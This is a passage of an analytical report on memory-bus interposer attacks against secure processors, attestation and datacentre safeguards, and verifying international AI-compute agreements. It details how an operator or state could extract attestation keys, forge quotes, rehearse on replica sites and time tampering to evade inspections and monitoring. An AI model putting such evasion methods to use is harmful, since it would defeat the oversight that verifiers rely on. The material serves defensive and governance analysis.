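Intel dropped the counters and the tree. Without them, memory protection adds only a short delay to each access. The Battering RAM researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), say Intel's and AMD's designs both give up freshness checks to protect more memory. They think a defence would require fundamentally redesigning memory encryption.

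The storage overhead now looks less severe. According to Wang, Kotra and colleagues' *Counter-light Memory Encryption* (2024), newer designs that let neighbouring blocks share part of a counter need only about 1.6% of memory for counters and tree, or 16 gigabytes per terabyte. Tags can be stored in server memory's error-correction bits. The extra reads are harder to avoid, especially for programs that access scattered memory locations, because the counters they need are seldom in the cache.

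Intel did keep strong protection in one place, the link between the processors in a two-processor server, which an attacker could also tap. Johnson and colleagues protect it with changing counters and checks against alteration and replay. This is much easier on a link than in memory, because the two ends only have to agree on how many messages have passed. When a processor reads a block back from a memory module, it has to recognise whether that is the latest version, perhaps days after storing it.

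### Why an update cannot restore the counters

Chip makers can update microcode, the built-in instructions that control how a processor carries out complicated operations. But fixed circuits in the memory controller, not microcode, encrypt each block on its way to memory, and those circuits can't add a counter to the calculation. A tree would also need circuits to check tags, a cache for counters and protected storage for the top level.

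Wang and colleagues write that some current systems, including the Xeon they tested, already contain both kinds of memory encryption. If so, some of the necessary circuits may be present. But in its notices on the interposer attacks, Intel doesn't offer owners a counter mode they could switch on.

A longer key doesn't help either. AMD moved from 128-bit to 256-bit memory encryption keys with its Zen 4 Genoa processors, but the encryption is still deterministic, so an observer can learn about the data by comparing ciphertexts, without finding the key.

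Updates can change what happens around the encryption. After BadRAM, for example, AMD added a start-up check for memory aliases. The attestation report now shows whether the check has finished, so a remote verifier can require it. However, the Battering RAM attack takes effect only after the check, and KU Leuven concludes that the underlying hardware remains exposed. An operator who wants memory with guaranteed freshness would need different processors.

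### Partial repairs on current machines

Intel recommends one hardware feature, the cryptographic integrity mode of its memory encryption. The simpler logical mode only marks protected memory with an ownership bit, according to documentation from enclaive, a confidential-computing company. The cryptographic mode adds the 28-bit authentication code that stopped Battering RAM on TDX. Intel offers it on 5th-generation Xeons and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on 3rd-generation machines, so their owners would have to buy new servers to follow Intel's advice.

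The mode helps against aliasing but doesn't stop an interposer from reading memory traffic. The ciphertexts still repeat, and TEE.fail succeeded on a 5th-generation Xeon. Old data also remain valid when paired with their old code. DDRop doesn't have to copy either, because a module that never receives a write keeps both.

A 28-bit code is also much easier to guess than the 56-bit tags of the first SGX chips. At Gueron's figure of one millisecond per attempt, the expected time falls from two million years to about three days. Real attempts take much longer, and at one minute each, guessing would take about 500 years. Even a successful guess would normally give the attacker only scrambled data, because this encryption does not combine the data with a pad, which would let an attacker flip individual bits.

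Random masks and similar software changes can deal with the reading attacks. According to SecurityWeek, the repairs the WireTap researchers proposed included putting enough randomness into every encrypted block.

Intel could do this for its own signing programs without changing the hardware, since they are small enough for a specialist to rewrite the sensitive parts by hand. This looks like the most practical way to protect attestation keys on existing servers, although it would need careful testing because a single overlooked copy of a secret could undo the protection.

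Customers would also have to protect their own programs. Cipherfix automatically adds masks to finished programs, but Wichelmann and colleagues, some of whom helped develop it, consider it too unstable for practical use. Their newer tool, *OBELIX*, adds the masks when a developer compiles the program. It also moves data to a random new place after each access and fetches a whole group of items to obtain one, which hides the pattern of addresses that Membuster relied on. They acknowledge that it slows programs considerably. The TEE.fail researchers also recommend software countermeasures but expect them to be expensive, according to another report in The Hacker News (2025).

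Masks don't provide freshness. An attacker who alters traffic can restore an old masked value and its old mask together, and the program will combine them into an old secret that looks valid.

### Keeping secrets inside the package

Memory inside the processor package, like the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, would protect against an interposer reading or replaying data. But the maker fixes its capacity at the factory, whereas a server owner can add as much memory to ordinary sockets as customers need.

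A server chip wouldn't have to protect all its memory the same way. Johnson and colleagues note that Intel didn't design SGX around a single form of memory protection, and that the processor can already describe differently protected regions to software. A future chip could give a small region counters and a tree and leave the rest as it is now. Even the original 96 megabytes should be ample for the programs that sign quotes. This would prevent an interposer from extracting their keys, with little effect on other software, though a customer's keys would still leak if the customer's program ran outside that region.

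### Designs with counters at lower cost

Wang and colleagues, one of whom works at AMD, found that encryption without counters also slows memory access. On an Intel server, it added 10 nanoseconds to each read from memory and slowed programs with irregular access patterns by an average of 9%. Without a counter, the processor can't start decrypting until the data arrive. With one, it can often compute the pad needed for decryption before then.

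Their design stores the counter in the error-correction bits, so it arrives with the data, without a separate read. In their evaluation, programs with irregular memory access ran at 98% of their unencrypted speed. The design switches to encryption without counters when memory traffic is heavy, and in the worst case it was 1.4% slower than a system that always encrypts without counters.

This would appeal to a cloud company, but it wouldn't repair the weakness. The design doesn't protect against replay. Blocks that the processor writes during busy periods would also have repeating ciphertexts, and an operator could presumably create a busy period by running other programs on the server.

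Designs with a full tree have also become smaller. In *Baobab Merkle Tree for Efficient Secure Memory*, Thomas, Workneh and colleagues keep counter values in a table on the chip. They report that this lets their tree use between a quarter and a half as much space as a common earlier design, with no loss of speed.

AI chips may be easier to protect than general-purpose processors because neural networks process data layer by layer in a largely predictable order. *SeDA* (2025) uses this order to reduce the extra memory traffic, with codes for blocks, whole layers and the complete model. Such a design could protect an accelerator but not the processor beside it.

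A more radical approach is to put cryptography into the memory itself, which would make the memory bus resemble Intel's protected link between two processors. *YAVIN* (Fang, Tegge and colleagues, 2026) proposes memory chips that can calculate as well as store data. The processor and the memory establish a secret key, then encrypt everything that passes between them and add a check against alteration. The overhead compared with working on unencrypted data was 34% for small language models that use 8-bit numbers and 9.3% for models that use 32-bit numbers.

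The design is for computers outside large data centres and would need new memory chips as well as new processors. The user would also have to trust the memory chip, because data are unencrypted inside it while it works on them, although YAVIN exposes only some of the bits of each value at a time. An attacker would have to get inside the chip, which is much harder than fitting an interposer into its socket.

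## What do locked cages, cameras and known locations protect against?

Nobody can fit an interposer without opening the server, and chip makers leave it to the data centre's operator to prevent that. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* lists armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control at Google's data centres, and describes the security at Amazon's and Microsoft's as comparable. Such measures protect a server well against strangers and fairly well against dishonest employees, but not at all against the operator itself.

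### Between the fence and the memory socket

Fences, guards and fingerprint readers protect against outsiders. A criminal who has bought the equipment for a bus attack still has to get past them to use it on a cloud company's server.

In a colocation data centre, many companies rent space for their servers in the same building, so many people have a good reason to be inside. Each tenant locks its servers in a cage, usually made of steel mesh, or at least in racks with locked doors. A cage keeps out other tenants' technicians, cleaners and electricians. It adds less protection in a building where one cloud company owns everything, because most people inside work for that company.

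Some outsiders have to enter the cage, such as a manufacturer's engineer replacing a part. An employee escorts and watches them. The escort has to be honest and know what a normal repair looks like, because an attacker and an engineer replacing faulty memory would both open the server and take out a module.

None of this stops the employees whose job is to open servers, so the company relies on records instead. Card readers log who opened which door, cameras film the aisles, and work orders show which machine needed a repair. A technician who opens a different machine leaves evidence in all three records. The technician could still carry out an attack, but the company could probably find out who did it, and that risk deters most employees.

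Outside auditors check whether the company follows its own rules. They might compare a sample of the door log with the list of authorised staff, or ask whether people who left last year still have working cards. These checks catch a careless company, but auditors don't ordinarily open servers to look for extra hardware, and they mostly see the records the company gives them.

### What a cloud company has to lose

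A firm that rents servers from Google signs a contract, trusts Google's security and can sue if something goes wrong. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach argue that ordinary business customers therefore hardly needed proof of where their machines were. Many blockchain users have no such contract, and they and the server's owner may not know each other's identities.

A company's reputation protects even customers who would never sue. Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential-computing firmware until she left for Apple in 2025, says no sensible business would order its staff to steal from customers, because "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". Ritual's engineer, who quotes her, adds that a bus attack inside a large data centre needs several people who know about it. They have to obtain the equipment, get it past the guards, install it and retrieve the data, and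 any of them might talk.

If the company does not want to attack its customers, the most likely attacker is an employee acting alone. The controls work in large part because the guards, the security managers and the employee's colleagues all want to catch the attacker.

The argument is convincing for a company like Google, which would lose much more than it gained by stealing one customer's keys. It is weaker for a small hosting firm with a customer whose secrets are worth more than the firm itself. It also assumes that a theft would probably become public, but a company that needed only two or three loyal employees to carry it out might expect to keep it secret.

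### The briefcase

Bus attacks are harder to guard against when the equipment is portable and the work is quick. The TEE.fail equipment fits in a briefcase, and a news report quoted by Schneier describes a three-minute attack, while Ritual's engineer puts it at 15 minutes. The two figures may count different steps, but either would fit into an ordinary maintenance visit.

An outsider carrying the equipment in a briefcase still has to get through the door, so the demonstration doesn't make the perimeter useless. But it does show that the equipment won't necessarily give an attacker away, since technicians carry tools and electronics all day. Memory modules also fail regularly in a large data centre, so a technician handling the memory in an open server is a routine sight.

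The need for a modified kernel is a bigger obstacle for that technician. A company can divide the work so that the people who touch the hardware don't have administrator passwords and the administrators can't enter the server rooms. An attack then needs two dishonest employees instead of one. This division helps less with bare-metal servers, which customers rent whole and run with their own operating system, because the technician's accomplice could be a customer.

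The server also has to be off while someone installs the device, and monitoring software would normally record the restart. Staff are less likely to investigate it if servers at that site often restart for innocent reasons, which probably happens every day at a site with thousands of servers.

### What a camera can catch

A camera above the aisle can film someone pulling a server out of its rack, opening it and removing a memory module. If no work order covers that server, the security staff have a reason to stop the technician and inspect it. The footage alone probably wouldn't show whether anyone had tampered with the server, since a device between a module and its socket would be hard to see from the ceiling.

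A data centre's cameras can't record an attack that happened somewhere else. Someone could tamper with a server in a warehouse or on a lorry, or extract its keys before the data centre bought it, and the server would still be delivered with the correct paperwork.

A camera also cannot record a thief using a stolen key, because the forging happens on another computer. Suppose the company keeps its recordings for 90 days and the thief waits 100 days before forging the first quote. Even if a customer becomes suspicious at once and the certificate in the quote identifies the processor, the company will no longer have the recording of the person who opened that server. It may still have the door log, but that shows only who was in the room.

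Cameras protect keys only if someone compares the recordings with the work orders while the recordings still exist, and opens any server that had an unexplained visit. If they find an interposer, they have to assume that the key has been stolen. Removing the device protects only future keys.

### Showing that the server is behind the guards

These precautions help a remote user only if the server is in the guarded building, and a standard quote gives no evidence of that. Google publishes the firmware that its confidential virtual machines use. Ritual's engineer points out that anyone could run that firmware on a machine in a basement and obtain a TDX quote that looked just like one from Google's data centre.

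Microsoft and Amazon already deal with this by signing their own statements. *TEE engineering Part 1*, a 2024 forum post, explains that users of Microsoft's attestation service verify Microsoft's signature, which states that the enclave is running legitimately in Microsoft's cloud, rather than checking the enclave directly. Secret Network now lets machines in Microsoft's cloud join without individual approval, while other machines must be on a list or approved by a vote. Amazon's signature for its Nitro system goes further, covering both the software and its location, but Nitro doesn't encrypt memory and offers no defence against an Amazon employee with physical access.

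Each of these systems works with one company's machines. Most of the newer schemes build on an identifier unique to one processor or server, which the verifier receives with every quote. In its notice on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel suggests that owners show which platforms they control.

**A list of approved processors** is the simplest version, and Google now has one. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a public registry where users can look up the processor identifier from a quote's certificate. The registry returns the server's region (us-central1 in the sample record) and when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates (a date in February 2026). A second check ties the quote to one customer's virtual machine, so another customer's quote won't pass in its place.

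The sample record is unsigned, so a user trusts it because it came from Google's website. It shows that Google claims the processor as its own, but not that the server is still in the same room. The check still stops a forger using a processor in a basement, because that processor isn't in the registry. Flashbots has already added the check to its verification software, where it takes a single web request. Flashbots would have preferred a method open to every hosting company, but used Google's because it was available.

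Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which an owner vouches for the identifier in a server's quotes, are meant to be that general method. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard from July, also allows a cloud provider or fleet manager to sign on the owner's behalf. Intel doesn't sign the endorsements.

An endorsement names the server's owner, preferably by internet domain, but doesn't mention locks or cameras, or even identify the building the server is in. A user who sees a large cloud company's name has to infer that the server is well guarded. The draft also leaves users to decide which signers to trust, and warns that an endorsement is "only as trustworthy as" its signer.

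Withdrawing an endorsement is awkward because the format has no way to revoke a single one. Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. An owner who sells a server can make its endorsement useless with a factory reset. Otherwise, the signer can revoke the certificate used to issue the endorsement, but this also cancels every other endorsement issued with it. A large company can reduce the number cancelled by using a separate certificate for each batch of servers.

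Intel has released the software in stages. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announced a first version that could only extract the identifiers. The July draft describes tools that also sign and check endorsements. There seems to be no public example yet of a cloud company issuing endorsements to customers.

**TEE Anchor**, which Sakurai published in September 2026, extends the idea beyond Intel. An organisation signs a certificate for the identifier of each processor it manages, whether the processor has SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP or Arm's equivalent. The verifier checks the quote in the usual way, then compares the identifier in the quote with the one in the certificate. Signing the attestation key instead would be less practical, because that key changes with the firmware.

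Any organisation can do this without the chip maker's help, and it can revoke a single machine's certificate as soon as it suspects a theft. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on TDX. The software is a public prototype, and Sakurai lists deployment as future work. The Arm tests ran on an emulator because no suitable hardware was on sale.

TEE Anchor assumes that no attacker can physically reach the organisation's machines. It therefore stops a forger elsewhere from impersonating the organisation, but the organisation must guard against dishonest technicians itself. Sakurai also excludes tampering before delivery. A factory reset on arrival could help, but the paper leaves resettable identifiers for later work. Without them, a key stolen from a server before its sale might still match the new owner's certificate.

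### Witnesses and a second chip

With those three schemes, a user relies on the word of the company that runs the server, but Proof of Cloud involves other organisations. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared database of processors, and its members witness a machine's identity check in the provider's building before adding its processor. According to Sakurai, each addition also needs a majority vote. The signed entry links the processor to a place and shows that several organisations accepted the evidence for that link.

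zkVerify (2025) described one of these ceremonies in December. The participants prepared scripts in advance, sent the machines random challenges and verified the TDX quotes as they arrived. A sixth machine was to follow within weeks, which gives an idea of the scale. Gloria Z's example of a 10,000-GPU site would need 1,250 such checks, and the witnesses could still vouch only for the day they came. An operator could open the server after they had left.

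The alliance plans two further levels, one with cryptographic evidence of location and one with continuous monitoring. Ritual's engineer reports that neither was in operation, and that the public log described in the alliance's charter couldn't yet be searched.

The cryptographic level would use a method called Data Center Execution Assurance, which Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach helped to design. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that holds its own keys and records what the machine loads at start-up. The data centre certifies the TPM's key, and the confidential virtual machine includes a hash of that key in its quote. A verifier can check that the quote and the TPM's statement refer to the same key, and that their records of the start-up agree. If an operator runs the virtual machine in a basement but presents a statement from a TPM in a data centre,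 the quote and the statement shouldn't match.

The designers have built a prototype on Google Cloud. Unlike Intel's endorsements, it gives evidence about the host's software as well as its location. But the link between the two chips depends on a genuine Intel quote. Someone with a stolen Intel key could presumably rent a real server in the data centre, write the hash of its TPM's key into a false quote and use that TPM for the other half of the evidence. To catch this, the verifier would also need a list of approved processors.

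### When the signer lies

Suppose a hosting company signs an endorsement for a server that is really in its director's garage. The processor is genuine, the quote is valid and the identifier matches the endorsement. A user has nothing else to check, because Intel's signature shows who made the processor but not who can open the server.

Google could mislead users in the same way with a false registry entry, and an organisation could do so with a false TEE Anchor certificate. Proof of Cloud makes this harder because enough members would have to collude, or the operator would have to deceive them during the ceremony.

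Signatures help once a lie has been discovered. Anyone who kept the endorsement can show that the company vouched for that server, which is why Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach call the cloud provider a named, accountable participant. A saved copy of Google's unsigned record would be weaker evidence. But in either case someone has to discover where the server was, or that somebody had opened it, and the cloud provider's own employees are best placed to know.

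Ritual's engineer compares the three big cloud companies and concludes that with all of them "you trust the operator". Schneier objects that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. Both are right, because the fix for bus attacks is to trust the cloud company again. The processor still keeps out remote hackers and administrators. Against anyone who can reach the memory sockets, a user depends on whoever controls access to the cage, and on that party having more to lose than to gain by abusing it.

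## Why do these safeguards fail when the operator is a state?

A cloud company's locks and cameras work because the company wants to catch anyone who attacks its servers. Under an agreement between rival states, the company's own government may be planning the attack. Gloria Z stresses this difference in a June 2026 post for the governance fellowship of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. According to the post, cameras and locked cages help deter physical attacks "in normal cases", but extracting keys from the memory bus is "relatively low-hanging fruit" in a treaty setting.

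The post gives its author's own views and no new experiments, but the results of TEE.fail support the claim.

### The guards work for the suspect

Cankaya's MIRI working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes the worst case, in which the prover is a government acting together with all its country's companies. The security manager who would stop a dishonest technician in a commercial data centre then has orders to let the technician in. The operator also writes the work orders, keeps the door logs and stores the recordings, so an auditor who compares them learns only that they agree with one another.

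A state also has less reason to fear whistleblowers. An employee who reveals a secret state programme may go to prison, whereas one who reveals that a cloud company robs its customers may be seen as a hero. Some staff may also believe the programme is right. A defector could still expose it, but the verifier can't rely on that.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND recommends routine sweeps for unauthorised devices to protect weights from criminals and dishonest employees. To stop most ordinary operations by leading states, it adds detailed logs of all access and, where available, confidential computing. These precautions make sense for a company that fears a foreign spy, which wants the sweep to find the spy's device. They do much less for a foreign inspector, because the operator carries out the sweep and decides what to report.

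Cankaya assumes that the verifier may also be a hostile government that wants to steal the prover's weights, code and training data. The verifier therefore can't send its own guards to take over the building, and an honest prover has good reason to limit what inspectors may open or touch. Because a dishonest prover can give the same reason, the verifier can't tell from a refusal whether the prover is honest.

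### A thousand people and a billion dollars

RAND sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5 (definitions reproduced in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). An OC1 operation is roughly what one person with some professional knowledge could do in several days with up to $1,000. OC3 covers ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. It also covers insiders, such as disgruntled employees, who have far less money but already have access to sensitive systems. Commercial cages and cameras mainly protect against these insiders.

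OC5 describes the few operations that the most capable states care about most. Each involves about 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of anything public. They can use infrastructure that the state has built over decades, intercept communications and rely on legal protection.

The published bus attacks need very little of a state's $1 billion budget. Their equipment fits within the $1,000 budget of an OC1 amateur, although they require more skill and access than such an amateur has. A state would need the rest of its money for attacks that no academic group has demonstrated, such as reading the fused secrets of a current server processor under a microscope. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows for states spending even more, potentially billions of dollars, to defeat verification.

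The cost of a single attack is a poor guide to what a state would do. RAND points out that states develop a method once and use it many times, so each further attack costs much less than the first. Once a team has a working interposer and its software, attacking another server of the same model takes little more than a technician's time.

RAND's categories may even understate the problem, because most of its analysis concerns a foreign state that breaks in secretly. RAND warns that organisations find it significantly harder to protect themselves where the intelligence services use state power on their own soil. A foreign OC5 team might spend most of its effort getting a person or a device into the building, while a prover under a treaty already has access.

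Nobody outside these services can say with much confidence what they can do. The experts RAND consulted agreed far less about the most capable attackers than about criminals and amateurs. Many with a national security background also said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Practice on identical machines

Cankaya accepts that attackers could secretly test their methods on replicas of the declared site, and would then use only those that worked reliably.

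Practice matters because a failed attempt may leave a broken server for the operator to explain. Suppose a team needs to tap 13 servers and each attempt has a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all 13 succeed is 0.9^13, or about 25%. If practice reduces the failure rate to one in 1,000, the chance rises to about 99%, so inspectors relying on failed attempts to reveal the attack would probably see none.

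The verifier is very unlikely to find the workshop. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that, if a state actively hides them, other countries can't rule out secret facilities with computing power equal to 10,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A workshop with a dozen servers is far smaller and would use about as much electricity as an ordinary office building.

But practice can't cover everything, because a replica data centre is only as accurate as the prover's knowledge of the verifier's equipment. If inspectors bring sensors that the prover has never examined, or choose servers in a way the prover can't predict, the team has to take some risks for the first time at the real site.

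### Pressure on the chip makers

An operator with a chip maker's help may not need an interposer. Gloria Z notes that anyone who can certify a new key can forge reports without a chip. Nobody would then have to open a server, so inspectors would find no sign of tampering however many servers they examined.

Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies. Under an agreement between the United States and China, the American government would control its own data centres and could also pressure the firms whose certificates make quotes believable. The Chinese government would control only its own data centres, unless it recruited or coerced the firms' employees. So China would have more reason to doubt an American quote than the United States would to doubt a Chinese one, even if both came from the same model of processor.

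Gloria Z thinks rivals would probably not accept an arrangement that relied only on chip makers from one country. Letting an auditor into the factories wouldn't solve this, because everyone else would then have to trust the auditor. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments".

Commercial demand may not fix this, because a company gains a lot from protecting its customers against hackers but little from protecting them against a hostile state. Gloria Z also expects some verifiers to become careless, ignoring key revocations or skipping signature checks, and would look for such lapses first if planning an attack. The post nevertheless calls the security problems of TEEs "numerous and fixable", given years of testing and chip designs that outsiders can examine. That may be right about software flaws and bus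 attacks, but Gloria Z is less sure about the chip makers' power to create keys, and lists it among the problems with no settled solution.

### The covert adversary

A state that could cheat might decide not to, for fear that others would find out. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, call this kind of opponent a covert adversary, one who will break the rules in any way that helps but doesn't want to be caught. They think this describes behaviour in many business, political and diplomatic settings, where exposure brings embarrassment and loss of reputation.

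Cankaya sums up the idea as a condition. Deterrence works if

p × L > G

where p is the chance of detection, L is the penalty and G is the gain from cheating. Suppose a secret training run is worth 100 to a state, and exposure would cost it 300 in sanctions and lost trust. The state should then stay honest if the chance of detection is more than one in three.

Aumann and Lindell apply the idea to two parties who want to compute something together without showing each other their data. One party prepares several scrambled versions of the calculation. The other opens all but one, checks that they are correct and uses the unopened one. If one of ten versions is false, the check misses it only when it is the one left unopened, so cheating is caught nine times in ten. This takes far less computation than a method that makes cheating impossible, but Aumann and Lindell state explicitly that cheating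 may still succeed.

Their check works because opening a false version always reveals its fault, and because the cheater can't change anything after handing the versions over. An inspector who opens a server can't count on either condition. The operator might have removed the interposer a month ago, and the server might now look exactly like its neighbours.

Aumann and Lindell also distinguish between a cheat who loses the proceeds when caught and one who keeps them. A state might well keep them, since it could hand over one copy of a trained model and hide another. If the possible gain were 100 and the chance of detection were 87%, a penalty of 15 would outweigh the possible gain, provided detection always came early enough to deprive the state of it. If the state kept the model, the penalty would have to be about 115.

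### Does a cheat have to stay hidden every time?

Someone defending a computer against ordinary hackers has to stop every attack, while the hackers can keep trying after they fail. Cankaya argues that a treaty reverses this, because a state that wants to stay covert loses if it is caught even once. The verifier can therefore use several imperfect checks, since only one of them has to work.

Small daily chances of detection accumulate, which is a strong argument against cheating that creates new risks every day. Suppose a secret training run lasts 100 days and the verifier has a 1% chance of noticing it each day, independently of the other days. The chance that the state escapes detection is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the verifier has about a 63% chance of catching it.

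An operator who steals a key faces most of the risk of discovery while extracting it, which can take less than an hour. Quotes forged with the key carry valid signatures, so checking them on each of the next 100 days gives a verifier no new chance of discovery. Power readings and other independent evidence would still give the verifier more chances as the weeks passed.

The prover can also choose which check to face. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a set of checks is roughly as good as its weakest part, because a rational cheater will take the route with the lowest chance of detection. Suppose three independent checks have detection rates of 90%, 60% and 10%. If one act of cheating has to pass all three, the chance of catching it is 1 − (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.9), or about 96%. If each check covers a different way of cheating, the prover will choose the way that has only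 a 10% chance of being caught.

Cankaya's argument assumes the first arrangement and the argument from the weakest part assumes the second, so the two don't really conflict. Much depends on whether the verifier's checks overlap. If they all rely on the same quote, they add little to one another, because one stolen key defeats them all.

The search for hidden facilities may be a weaker part of verification than the secure processors. A state that could hide a facility with 10,000 GPUs would have little reason to forge attestation quotes for 100 GPUs in a building that inspectors visit. *How to Catch a GPU* identifies the search as the part of verification most likely to become intractable as the size of facility that matters gets smaller. Better chips alone would then push the cheating into hidden facilities.

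In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues recommend combining tools because all of them are imperfect. They think states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

### Inspecting 200 processors

Random inspections are the obvious way to make a state fear detection. Suppose a site has 10,000 processors, each in its own server. The operator has tampered with 100 of them, and inspectors open 200 servers chosen at random.

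The inspectors examine 2% of the processors, so each altered one has a 98% chance of going unexamined. The chance that all 100 altered processors go unexamined is about 0.98^100, or 13%. If tampering leaves traces that inspectors can recognise, they therefore have an 87% chance of finding at least one altered processor. Few states would take that risk if the penalty were serious.

Now suppose that tampering leaves no traces, and that the operator attached all 100 devices on the same day in a 90-day period. If the inspectors come once, on a random day, they can find a device only if they choose that day, so the chance is 87% divided by 90, or about 1%.

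The chance of detection also falls when the operator alters fewer processors. If only one is altered, inspectors have a 2% chance of finding it, even if the traces are permanent. The table also includes 13, the number of servers needed to hold 100 GPUs at eight per server, and shows the penalty needed to outweigh a gain of 100.

| Altered processors | Evidence | Chance that inspectors find any | Penalty needed |
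|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Lasting traces | 87% | 115 |
| 13 | Lasting traces | 23% | About 430 |
| 1 | Lasting traces | 2% | 5,000 |
| 100 | Devices present on one day in 90, no traces | 1% | About 10,000 |

These figures are illustrative, and the result depends most on whether traces last. It also depends on the inspectors' skill. If they recognised only one in ten of the altered servers they opened, the 87% in the first row would fall to about 18%. There seems to be no published test of how well inspectors can distinguish a server that once held an interposer from one that never did.

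The calculation also assumes that the prover doesn't know in advance which servers the inspectors will choose, and that it has declared all its processors, because inspectors can't sample servers in a building they don't know about.

More frequent visits help, but to get back to 87% in the last case, inspectors would have to examine 200 processors on every one of the 90 days. They would have to open servers 18,000 times, and the operator, which fears they might steal its secrets, would have to shut each server down. Continuous monitoring avoids the need to arrive on the right day.

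### One per cent of a site

A verifier could accept a low chance of finding one or two altered servers if so few didn't matter. By Cankaya's standard, a good system makes cheating either very likely to be caught or too small to have serious consequences. Whether 13 servers are too few to matter depends on what the agreement forbids.

Gloria Z estimates that 100 of a site's 10,000 GPUs could reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 100 days. More exactly, it would take 116 days if the GPUs ran continuously at full speed, or about 290 days at 40% of that speed.

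Under such a strict threshold, an operator needs to tamper with only 13 of the site's 1,250 servers. If the tampering leaves lasting traces, inspectors who open 25 servers (2%) have a 23% chance of finding at least one of the 13. For a 90% chance, they would have to open about 200, or nearly one in six. If the devices were present on only one day in 90 and left no traces, a single visit to open 25 servers would have about a 1 in 390 chance of finding one.

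A higher threshold would make the verifier's job easier. At 10^26 operations, the same 100 GPUs would need almost 32 years. To finish in 116 days, an operator would have to use all 10,000 GPUs and forge quotes for every server on the site. Inspectors who opened just 25 servers would be certain to find traces, if traces last. So an agreement that tries to prevent small training runs needs much better physical evidence than one that forbids only very large ones.

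### When an alarm looks like a fault

A suspicious result doesn't prove that the operator cheated. Cankaya gives the example of a cryptographic hash that fails to match, which could be caused by a secret workload, a mistake in the checking software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory.

A cheat can escape even when each check is very accurate, because false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Cankaya expects a verification system to screen millions of workloads a day. Suppose it makes two million comparisons a day and an innocent fault spoils one in a million. The verifier then gets two false alarms a day, or 200 in 100 days. If a real violation causes one more alarm in that time, and the verifier can fully investigate only 20, it has about a 10% chance of investigating the right one, so the cheat will probably escape despite triggering an alarm.

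An interposer in a memory socket is much harder to explain as a fault, but the prover could blame a rogue employee or a foreign spy, or accuse the inspectors of planting it. These excuses are more believable because interposers are cheap enough for almost anyone to buy.

A verifier that wants other countries to join in sanctions also has to convince them that the state cheated. Cryptographers found the same problem in the covert model. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (Kolesnikov and Malozemoff, 2015) explains that the honest party in the original version may catch a cheat but can't prove it to anyone else. *Calling out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi) had already proposed a version that lets third parties check an accusation. A forged quote gives the verifier no such proof, because its signature is valid.

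Treating every alarm as a violation would be no better, because an honest state that expects punishment for ordinary faults gains little by staying honest. Cankaya warns that the agreement would soon collapse. He cites the mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as an example of what can happen when governments act on ambiguous technical evidence.

Cankaya proposes testing the system before using it, so that both sides know its usual faults, and agreeing in advance on a procedure for investigating any other faults. At each step the prover would disclose more, until the investigation established either an error or deliberate cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also considers ambiguous findings and attribution potentially manageable. But Cankaya leaves the details of the procedure open and asks what negotiators could learn from inspections of nuclear,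 chemical and biological weapons. The later steps would be the hardest to agree on, because they might require the prover to reveal the same code and data that made both sides want attestation.

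## Which verification designs survive a stolen key?

A forged quote succeeds when the verifier has nothing to check it against. Researchers have proposed two remedies. One keeps a trusted chip in the prover's data centre but seals it in an enclosure that either shows when it has been opened or disables the hardware inside. In the other, the verifier keeps fingerprints of the data entering and leaving the machines, and each side later repeats some of the work on its own hardware, so the verifier doesn't need signed statements from the prover's chips.

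### A processor that watches the accelerator

Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a sealed design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) in *Part II*, the technical volume of a three-part report. FlexHEG adds two components to an AI accelerator (a GPU or similar chip). A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and checks whether its work follows agreed rules. A secure enclosure surrounds both and protects them against tampering.

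If the work complies, the guarantee processor signs a certificate of compliance. The developer can show the certificate to a verifier without revealing the model or the data. The guarantee processor can be much simpler than the accelerator, so its designers could publish the whole design for outsiders to examine, while the accelerator's maker keeps its trade secrets.

The guarantee processor needs data that the operator can't fake. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing it on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator, an arrangement they call an interlock. On existing machines, this could mean replacing the network card. The interlock could also encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure. They estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take about 3% of the chip's computing power.

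The certificate still depends on a signing key. A thief who extracted the key could forge certificates, much as Intel quotes can be forged today, but would first have to get through the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne also suggest installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority's result. If the verifier required matching certificates from two of them, one stolen key wouldn't be enough, although an intruder inside the enclosure could attack all three.

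None of this will be ready soon. An early prototype measures an accelerator's power use, far less than an interlock would monitor. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with a built-in guarantee processor would displace older ones in frontier AI between 3.7 and 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. A manufacturer that had started in April 2025, when their report appeared, would reach that point between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Adding the parts to existing accelerators would be quicker, but an attacker could disconnect the added parts more easily.

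### When is a broken seal enough?

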